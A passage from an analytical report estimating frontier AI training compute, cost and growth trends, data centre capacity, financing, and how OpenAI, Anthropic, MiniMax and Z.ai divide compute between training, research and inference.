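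200,000 H100s × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 7.9 × 10⁶ seconds × 40% ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A similar calculation for GPT-5.5 can start from Nvidia's statement that its first cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips, set up with OpenAI, had completed several large training runs. Nvidia did not say how much of the cluster any one run used, so the last two rows below assume a run used all of it.

| Chips, for three months | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth a year since Grok 4 |
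|---|---|---|---|
| A third of 500,000 Trainium2, 8-bit | 30% | 5 × 10²⁶ | none |
| 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium2, 8-bit | 40% | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | about 3.4× |
| 100,000 GB200s, 16-bit | 40% | 8 × 10²⁶ | about 1.8× |
| 100,000 GB200s, 8-bit | 40% | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | about 4.3× |

The first two rows give estimates for the same company at the same time. They differ by a factor of 2.5 because one analyst assumed fewer chips and lower utilisation. Both analysts assumed 8-bit arithmetic throughout. With 16-bit arithmetic, each estimate would be half as large, and the first would put Mythos at about the scale of GPT-4.5.

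Mythos's abilities don't establish whether the largest training runs kept growing after GPT-4. The essay quotes Anthropic crediting a research advance it would not detail publicly, and treats a larger training run as only another likely factor. Its author looked for reliable compute estimates for recent models and found none.

Some of the guesses concern "Spud", an OpenAI model in development in early 2026. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) and The Next Web both identify it as GPT-5.5. Sceptics point out that Spud had reportedly only just finished pre-training in late March, which would leave a month for post-training and safety tests.

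In late 2025, You thought that no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would appear until 2027, so if any of these runs did reach that size, it came earlier than expected. Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5 is also hard to check. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, but there appears to be no public compute estimate for either, or for Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

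### Is growth still on trend?

If the largest run had continued to grow 4–5× a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, then by December 2026, 1.4 years later, it would have reached:

5 × 10²⁶ × 4^1.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

5 × 10²⁶ × 5^1.4 ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

No public estimate of a released model reaches this level, and the highest figure in the table above is less than half of the lower value. But those models date from April, when the trend implied only 1.4 to 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the higher guesses roughly matched it. The starting point is also uncertain. If Grok 4 took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as 40% utilisation implies, the December range falls to between 2.4 and 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

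Some developers could now do a run of that size. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 3.5 to 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP takes 560,000 to 770,000 H100e for three months. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, has 1.5 million H100e. An older Epoch AI page lists about 700,000 for the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. At $2 per H100-hour, the run would cost roughly $2.5 billion to $3.4 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

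Most of the training for a model on sale in December 2025 must have happened months earlier, on the chips running then. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre in December 2025 could do a little over 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, or perhaps twice as much in 8-bit. Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double this capacity by the end of 2026. A training run large enough to match the trend therefore became practical at a single site only during 2026, and the first may still be under way or in testing.

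The lack of a larger estimate is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because the companies most able to train a larger model now disclose so little. A developer could settle the question by disclosing the number of active parameters and the number of tokens processed, including those from reinforcement learning. Chip-hours would be almost as useful if the developer also gave the type of chip, the number format and the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Utilisation in pre-training is usually 30–50%, so the uncertainty it adds is less than a factor of two, which is smaller than the gap between the highest current guess and the trend.

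## What drove the growth, and can it continue?

A developer can increase the compute of a training run by using more chips, running them for longer, buying faster ones or wasting less of their speed. Epoch AI estimated how much each of these contributed among frontier models since 2018, leaving out utilisation because data on it are scarce:

| Driver | Growth a year | 10th–90th percentile | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
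|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 0.525 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 0.425 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 0.344 | 27% |

The shares come from logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithms add up to 1.294, so the number of chips accounts for 0.525 / 1.294 = 41% of the growth. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

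Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6× a year, below Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4.2× for training compute. The gap arises because some developers publish the number of chips but not the training time, or the reverse, so each rate covers a somewhat different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year, which is not significantly different from 4.2×. Utilisation rose about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with an estimate, but this does not explain the gap, because the 4.3× figure also leaves utilisation out.

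The shares are therefore approximate. When Epoch AI used the five largest models at each point in time instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth.

### The cost of a training run

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) defined the cost of a final training run as the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. They assumed that a chip is worth 72% of its price after a year, because newer chips offer more for the money. By this method, the cost of training frontier models grew 2.4× a year from 2016 to 2023 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Costs based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5× a year.

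GPT-4 cost $40 million by this method, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. The $40 million figure is more useful for judging whether a model earns back its cost, while $800 million is closer to what a new competitor would have to raise.

Cost growth of 2.4× a year is close to the growth in chip-hours (1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 2.6×), as expected if an hour on a leading chip costs about the same in each generation. Epoch AI's dashboard now lists faster cost growth, 3.5× a year, without an interval or a method. Combined with its 5× annual growth in training compute, that figure implies that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute each year (5 ÷ 3.5). This is close to the growth in AI chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates at 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%).

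Dividing annual compute growth of 4–5× by the older cost growth figure of 2.4× gives a larger improvement in compute per dollar, between 1.7× and 2.1× a year. Cottier and colleagues note that lower-precision number formats brought one-time gains on top of the steady improvement in chips. If developers have already used most of those gains, the same growth in compute now costs more, which may explain part of the rise in annual cost growth from 2.4× to 3.5×.

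The 49% is an average over two very different periods. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at about what those companies pay their manufacturers, so the figure is too favourable for anyone who rents them.

If training costs grow 2.4× a year from GPT-4's $40 million, a run at the start of 2027 would cost about $1 billion. At 3.5× a year, it would cost nearly $5 billion. Few later models can be used to test these rates. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million, or $2 for each of its 246 million chip-hours, which is closer to a rental price than to hardware depreciation. If GPT-4 would have cost about $80 million at rental prices, costs grew about 2.2× a year between the two models. Starting from $40 million instead gives 2.9×. Both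 rates are below 3.5×, but two models are weak evidence for a trend.

### How long can a run last?

The training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), according to Epoch AI. This can't continue for long, because a developer chooses most of its methods and hardware before the run begins. A competitor that starts later, with better methods and chips, can finish on the same day with a better model.

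Suppose that methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, and that a run has to end on a fixed date. If the run lasts T years, its effective compute (the amount of computation, adjusted for how good the methods and chips are) is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

A longer run adds chip time, but the exponential term shrinks because the methods and chips are older. The product is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and that hardware improves 1.35× a year for the same money, which gives

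T = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

On the current trend, frontier training runs would reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The best length depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve. It is about 12 months if they improve 2× a year and less than six months if they improve 6× a year.

The benefit of a longer run shrinks well before the limit. By the same formula, doubling a run from 4.3 to 8.6 months increases its effective compute by only 21%. Developers may therefore stop lengthening their runs before 2027.

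If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×. Developers could compensate by using more chips, and Epoch AI thinks they could add new ones during a run. But with chips getting 1.41× faster each year, the number of chips would have to grow 3.5× a year to keep compute growing at 5×, about double the historical rate of 1.69×.

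### Data centres and power

In November 2026, the largest AI data centre by power was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It had about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment, more than the 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses on average. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, which also covers sites under construction:

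| Data centre | Power now | Planned power | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | not among the top three | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | not among the top three | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | not among the top three | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

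About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 has slightly less power than New Carlisle but more computing capacity, equivalent to 1.5 million H100 GPUs, because its chips perform more computation per watt.

The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest site's power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3× a year. Computing capacity grew faster than power because chips became more efficient.

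Known plans suggest that this growth will slow. The largest site expected by January 2028 is Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e. That is 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026, or growth of about 2.2× a year. Companies may have plans that Epoch AI has not found, but they have little time to add another site of this size, because Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. That figure runs from the first visible construction until the site's total power reaches 1 GW, so it leaves out the time spent finding land and a power supply.

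Hyperion could still support a training run close to the trend. Using the whole site for three months, with 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, would give

3.7 × 10⁶ chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 7.9 × 10⁶ seconds × 40% ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The resulting model might come out in mid-2028. By then, training compute growing 4–5× a year from Grok 4 would have reached 3 to 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A five-month run would exceed the lower figure, but reaching the higher one would take several sites or a much longer run. This assumes that Meta finishes Hyperion on time and uses the whole site for one model. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to still have no working capacity in December, so nearly all of it would have to come online during 2027.

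### The share of the world's compute

A developer's compute can grow faster than the chip industry as long as the developer can take chips that would otherwise go to someone else. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The five were OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta. The rest probably went to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements, running open-weight models and serving smaller developers.

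The five developers' share of running chips depends on how quickly buyers install them. Epoch AI's newer median estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100e, and manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to enter service, about 16 million H100e were running and the five developers had 38% of them. If chips take six months, about 12 million were running and the share was 51%. The five developers therefore probably had less than half, but this isn't certain.

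OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI and Anthropic starting with a combined 20% share and growing at 4× a year while the world grows at 3×. After t years, their share is

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

World growth may be slower than 3×. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, according to Epoch AI, and if sales continue at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The table shows both cases:

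| Years from the start | Share if the world grows 3× a year | Share if the world grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | over 100% |

In Epoch AI's example, the two companies would run out of chips to take after 5.6 years, but if the world's compute grew 2.5× a year, they would run out after only 3.4 years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected even slower growth of 2.25× a year, with 1.35× from more efficient chips and 1.65× from higher production. At that rate, they would run out after 2.8 years.

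All five developers together have less room to keep growing faster than the world total. They start with 38–51% of the world's compute, and if theirs grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×, their share would reach 100% between 2028 and 2029. But there isn't enough data to tell whether Google's and Meta's frontier divisions are growing that fast.

Growth would probably slow before any of these dates, because other buyers also want chips and have long contracts for many of them. Rental prices had already risen about 30% in 2026 when Epoch AI published its estimate in May. But competitors sometimes give up capacity. That spring, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2.

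A developer's compute can grow only as fast as the world's once its share of the total stops rising. For world compute to keep growing 4× a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold each year, even if chip performance per dollar improves 49% a year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and about $7 trillion in 2029, or 6–7% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth possible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

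Progress would continue after that point. Even if spending stayed constant, the world's stock of chips would keep growing for years, and developers could devote a larger share of their compute to training. The largest training run could therefore keep growing faster than a developer's total capacity for a while.

### Can developers borrow enough?

The biggest cloud companies are on course for $770 billion of capital spending in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Continued growth would then depend increasingly on borrowing or savings.

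Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Its evidence is the nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's chips and data centres, an expansion Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPU chips, and $15.2 billion pays for five data centres.

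Much of this lending relied on companies with stronger credit than Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the chip debt. Google gave similar support for the data-centre rents. Investors did lend $4.5 billion for chips without Broadcom's guarantee, but at 8.5% interest instead of the 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. The rate is higher partly because these investors are repaid last.

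The case therefore shows that suppliers can help a fast-growing customer borrow tens of billions of dollars, but it is weaker evidence that they can do the same for hundreds of billions. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW of computing capacity for frontier developers through 2028. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the planned capacity would cost about $760 billion, fifteen times as much as the Anthropic deals.

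### Forecasts of continued growth

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Its analysis drew on planned expansions in chip production and electricity supply. Whether developers train models of that size depends on their willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, which the forecast does not assume. Reaching that size from Grok 4 would require training compute to grow 3.0× a year if the deadline is the end of 2030, or 3.8× a year if it is the beginning, so the forecast could come true even if growth slowed somewhat.

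Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, from 2025, examines trends in investment, data, hardware and energy as well as training and inference compute, and finds that all of them could continue to 2030. It considers a change in investor sentiment one of the most credible reasons they might not. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, according to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, although the conclusions are the authors' own.

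In a related analysis of power demand, Epoch AI expects training compute to keep growing 4–5× a year even though run length will probably grow more slowly. It argues that better algorithms have historically accompanied larger runs, and that reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to use more compute. The number of chips per run would then have to grow faster than it has so far. Planned data centres make this plausible until about 2028 but provide little evidence about the following two years.

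### Forecasts of a slowdown

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will want to see what one generation of AI earns before they pay for a much larger one. Bigger projects also take longer to build, so investors have to wait longer for that evidence:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
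| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory greatly upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2× a year, which would bring it to $1 trillion around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. The size of the delay is uncertain, and Epoch AI acknowledges that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase.

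Spending has grown faster than this forecast assumed. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Epoch AI now finds that OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. Lenders also financed Anthropic's expansion before its revenue surged. Some construction is ahead of schedule too. The forecast put Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it in 2028. However, nobody has yet tested the longest lead times in the table, which are for new chip factories.

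OpenAI's plans also pointed to a slowdown. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) converted the company's reported spending projections into FLOP, assuming that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On that assumption, OpenAI's total compute for research and training would follow its past trend until about 2028, then grow more slowly. The company's projections date from 2025 and may have changed since.

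Whitfill and colleagues then estimated what slower growth would mean for AI's abilities. They used the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Their model makes its growth proportional to growth in compute:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

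In one forecasting model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete at a given reliability. With slower compute growth, the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The model assumes that better algorithms depend only on the compute available for experiments, so it excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more chips. If they do, the delays would be shorter.

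*Slowdown After 2028* gives the most pessimistic forecast of the group. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that an increase as large as that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. If compute growing 5× a year took three to four times as long to double, its growth would fall to 1.5× to 1.7× a year. Better chips, improving at the current 49% a year, would provide about that much with no increase in spending. For the forecast to be right, investment in the largest training runs would therefore have to almost stop growing within about three years.

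## How do AI developers divide their compute?

AI developers use only a small part of their compute to train the models they release. The rest goes to inference and other R&D. Most of the evidence comes from press reports about OpenAI and Anthropic, and from the filings companies must make before selling shares to the public.

### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Roughly $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models, according to the Epoch AI estimate that Denain and Wu summarise. Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total cloud bill for the year at $6.8 billion, which leaves nearly $2 billion for inference. Final training runs therefore took about 7% of the company's compute spending, other R&D about two thirds, and inference a little over a quarter.

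The $500 million is uncertain because much of it is the cost of training GPT-4.5. At $2 per chip-hour, Epoch AI's ranges for that model's chip count and training time give a cost between $170 million and $790 million. Even $790 million would be 16% of the R&D total.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's cloud bill rose to $16.3 billion in 2025, split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Spending on R&D grew about 1.6-fold in a year, while spending on inference grew more than fourfold.

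These figures leave out some of the inference on OpenAI's models. Microsoft also sold access to the models through its own cloud, and OpenAI neither paid for that compute nor booked most of the revenue. Epoch AI thinks this capacity could be as large as 25% of OpenAI's own. If so, inference would take 60% of the combined compute in 2025 instead of 50%.

### The MiniMax and Z.ai study

OpenAI in 2024 is only one case and may be unusual. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, offer a comparison because they disclosed their spending on R&D compute in filings for their January 2026 share listings in Hong Kong. Both companies also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of their final training runs.

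Each company's spending over a year was compared with the models it released over a year starting one quarter later, because a developer pays for a model's training some months before releasing it. For MiniMax, the comparison used spending from October 2024 to September 2025 and models released in 2025.

The training compute of most of the models came from Epoch AI's database, in FLOP. Denain and Wu used the hardware method in reverse to turn this into H800 chip-hours, then multiplied by a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For a pre-training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, the two extremes are:

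35% utilisation at $1.50 an hour → 0.8 million hours → $1.2 million

15% utilisation at $3.00 an hour → 1.9 million hours → $5.6 million

To see how this uncertainty affected the result, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Each time, they drew one price and one level of utilisation and applied them to all the models. Separate draws for each model would have let the errors cancel out and made the result look more certain than it was.

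| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training compute the company did not disclose. Denain and Wu estimate that this compute cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. The $18 million is about 40% of MiniMax's training total. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the research that went into Hailuo.

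Other problems with the data suggest that the shares for both Chinese companies are too high. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only compute that it bought from others, although it also owns some equipment. The periods covered by the two companies' R&D figures are also doubtful. A separate Epoch AI breakdown of the same companies' filings gives MiniMax $142 million of R&D compute for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than the study gives for those months plus the previous quarter. If the nine-month figure is right, a full year would have cost up to about $190 million, and the share of final runs could be as low as 17%. The breakdown gives Z.ai $183 million for the first half of 2025. That leaves only $33 million of the study's figure for the previous half-year, so spending would have had to rise more than fivefold in six months.

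None of this changes the main finding that final runs are a minority of R&D spending. The result was similar for Olmo 3, a very different project, which used 18% of its H100-hours for final runs.

The differences between the companies are harder to interpret. A developer behind the frontier can learn from others which ideas work, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. The compute that produced Claude's answers would count as inference at Anthropic, not as R&D at MiniMax. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion about developers behind the frontier, because the comparison covers only three companies and their shares are so uncertain.

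### Why a share of spending is not a share of FLOP

Developers prepare a final training run carefully and keep its chips busy. Chips reserved for research spend more time idle while researchers fix bugs, restart failed jobs or decide what to try next. A dollar spent on research therefore usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run.

If final runs take a share s of the R&D money and use the chips r times as efficiently as other R&D, their share of the operations is

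s × r / (s × r + 1 − s)

Nobody outside the companies knows r. The table shows what two possible values would mean, assuming that both kinds of work use similar chips at similar prices:

| Developer | Share of spending | Share of FLOP if r = 2 | Share of FLOP if r = 3 | r at which final runs reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 18% | 24% | 9.4 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 22% | 30% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 37% | 47% | 3.4 |

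Final runs would be a minority of OpenAI's computing operations under any plausible value of r, but they could be close to half of MiniMax's. Low utilisation during reinforcement learning in the final runs would bring r closer to 1.

### R&D and inference at other developers

Before Anthropic published its accounts, Epoch AI estimated how the company divided its 2025 compute spending, using reports in The Information, a technology news site. The site reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models, which Epoch AI took to mean all R&D compute. It also reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. The other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, was the cost of serving customers, and Epoch AI treated all of it as inference compute. If that amount included other costs, such as customer support, Anthropic spent less than $2.7 billion on inference.

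| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

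Inference takes a larger share of compute at companies with more customers. Z.ai's revenue in those six months was only $27 million. It also publishes the parameters of many of its models, so others can run them and pay for the inference themselves.

The shares for OpenAI and Anthropic are not quite comparable. Anthropic pays for the compute used when Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, whereas OpenAI did not pay for the compute used when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models. Epoch AI estimates that sales through other companies' clouds accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Excluding that compute would lower Anthropic's inference share from 40% to about 33%.

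Anthropic has since begun to release its own data. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and includes a snapshot from inside the company. Anthropic also plans to have independent evaluators monitor such figures.

### What Anthropic's accounts add

In October 2026 Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. It made several years of its accounts public in its *S-1*, the registration document for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

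The accounts make it possible to check the $6.8 billion that the press had reported for all of 2025. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives Anthropic's compute expense per dollar of revenue for two of the quarters in the filing. Multiplying by revenue, and subtracting from the half-year totals, gives the expense for four quarters:

| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure expense |
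|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.94 billion |
| April–June 2025 | $1.39 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $3.4 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $5.6 billion |

If the expense grew at a steady rate between the second and third rows, the two quarters in between cost about $1.9 billion and $2.5 billion. The total for 2025 would then be $6.7 billion, very close to the press figure. The reported revenue of $4.5 billion was also close to the $4.6 billion in the filing.

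Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, which relies on unnamed sources, put Anthropic's Amazon bill at $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025. The same interpolation gives a total of about $4.2 billion for Anthropic over those months. Amazon's share would be 63%, which is plausible for one of Anthropic's two main suppliers.

EconoTimes and Parekh report only Anthropic's total compute expense, not its division between R&D and inference. In the second quarter of 2026, that total was 48 cents per dollar of revenue, down from $2.51 in early 2025. On Epoch AI's reading of the gross margin, inference alone cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate, inference would have cost $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than the entire compute bill. Inference must therefore have become much cheaper relative to revenue,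 so the 2025 margin doesn't show how Anthropic divided its 2026 expense.

Anthropic's compute spending kept rising after June. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates its spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is higher but growing more slowly. Anthropic spent 37% as much as OpenAI in 2024 and 42% as much in 2025. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion, or 58% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend.

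### How Epoch AI turns electrical power into chips

Spending is an imperfect measure of computing capacity because prices differ between chips and contracts. OpenAI has also disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses. The total was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, tripled to 0.6 GW over the following year, and had reached 1.9 GW when 2025 ended. Epoch AI converts these figures into H100-equivalents.

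Epoch AI first corrects the 1.9 GW power figure, which could mean IT power (the peak draw of the computing equipment) or the power of the whole site, including cooling. A site draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as its computing equipment. Epoch AI gives the IT power reading a 90% chance, partly because the other reading would imply surprisingly few chips. It also allows for rounding and some error in OpenAI's own number. Its estimate is 1,950 MW of IT power, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

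Next, Epoch AI estimates which chips used that power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. Assuming a longer delay reduces the estimated number of newer Blackwell chips, which perform more operations per watt.

The last step divides the power for each type of chip by what one chip needs, including its share of the server and other IT equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 W and a GB200, a Blackwell chip, about 2,090 W. But a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e. The effect of the mix is easiest to see by supposing that OpenAI had only one type:

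1,950 MW ÷ 1,453 W per H100 ≈ 1.3 million H100e

1,950 MW ÷ 2,090 W per GB200 × 2.53 ≈ 2.4 million H100e

Epoch AI's estimate for the actual mix is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

As a check, Epoch AI converted OpenAI's cloud bill into chips using rental prices. This gave 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, almost the same as the estimate from power. For the end of 2024 it gave 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 from power, though the intervals overlap. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its year-end power directly, while estimating year-end chips from a yearly bill requires assumptions about how spending grew during the year.

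### Five developers in December 2025

Epoch AI has made similar estimates for the five frontier developers with the most compute. They cover research, training and inference together:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
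| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The order of the first two is uncertain. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use, and outsiders have to guess how much goes to advertising, recommendations and cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total. Even with complete internal records, the division might be unclear, because some of DeepMind's research also supports Google's other products.

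Anthropic's figure has a weaker basis than OpenAI's. It starts from an estimate that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity, which OpenAI, a competitor, gave its own investors in a memo. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or that its Amazon and Google chips are cheaper.

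The quarterly expenses support the first explanation but may not explain the whole gap. Interpolation puts Anthropic's spending at a rate of nearly $12 billion a year at the end of 2025, well above the $6.8 billion it spent over the full year. Spread over 1.19 million H100e, that is about $1.10 per H100e-hour, compared with the $1.95 Epoch AI assumed for Anthropic in 2024. At the low end of the interval, 842,000 H100e, the price would be about $1.60. Either Anthropic's chips were very cheap, or its fleet was probably nearer the low end of the range.

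The table is already a poor guide to late 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter spending equals almost $40 billion a year, which would be enough to rent 2.3 million H100e at $2 an hour or 4.2 million at $1.10. Anthropic rents part of its capacity from SpaceXAI, which now also rents chips to Google.

### What one model's training compute represents

OpenAI's final runs took about 7% of its compute spending in 2024, and an estimate from chips instead of money gives a similar share. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's fleet at 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If it grew at a steady rate, the average over the year was

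(386,000 − 103,000) / ln(386,000 / 103,000) ≈ 214,000 H100e

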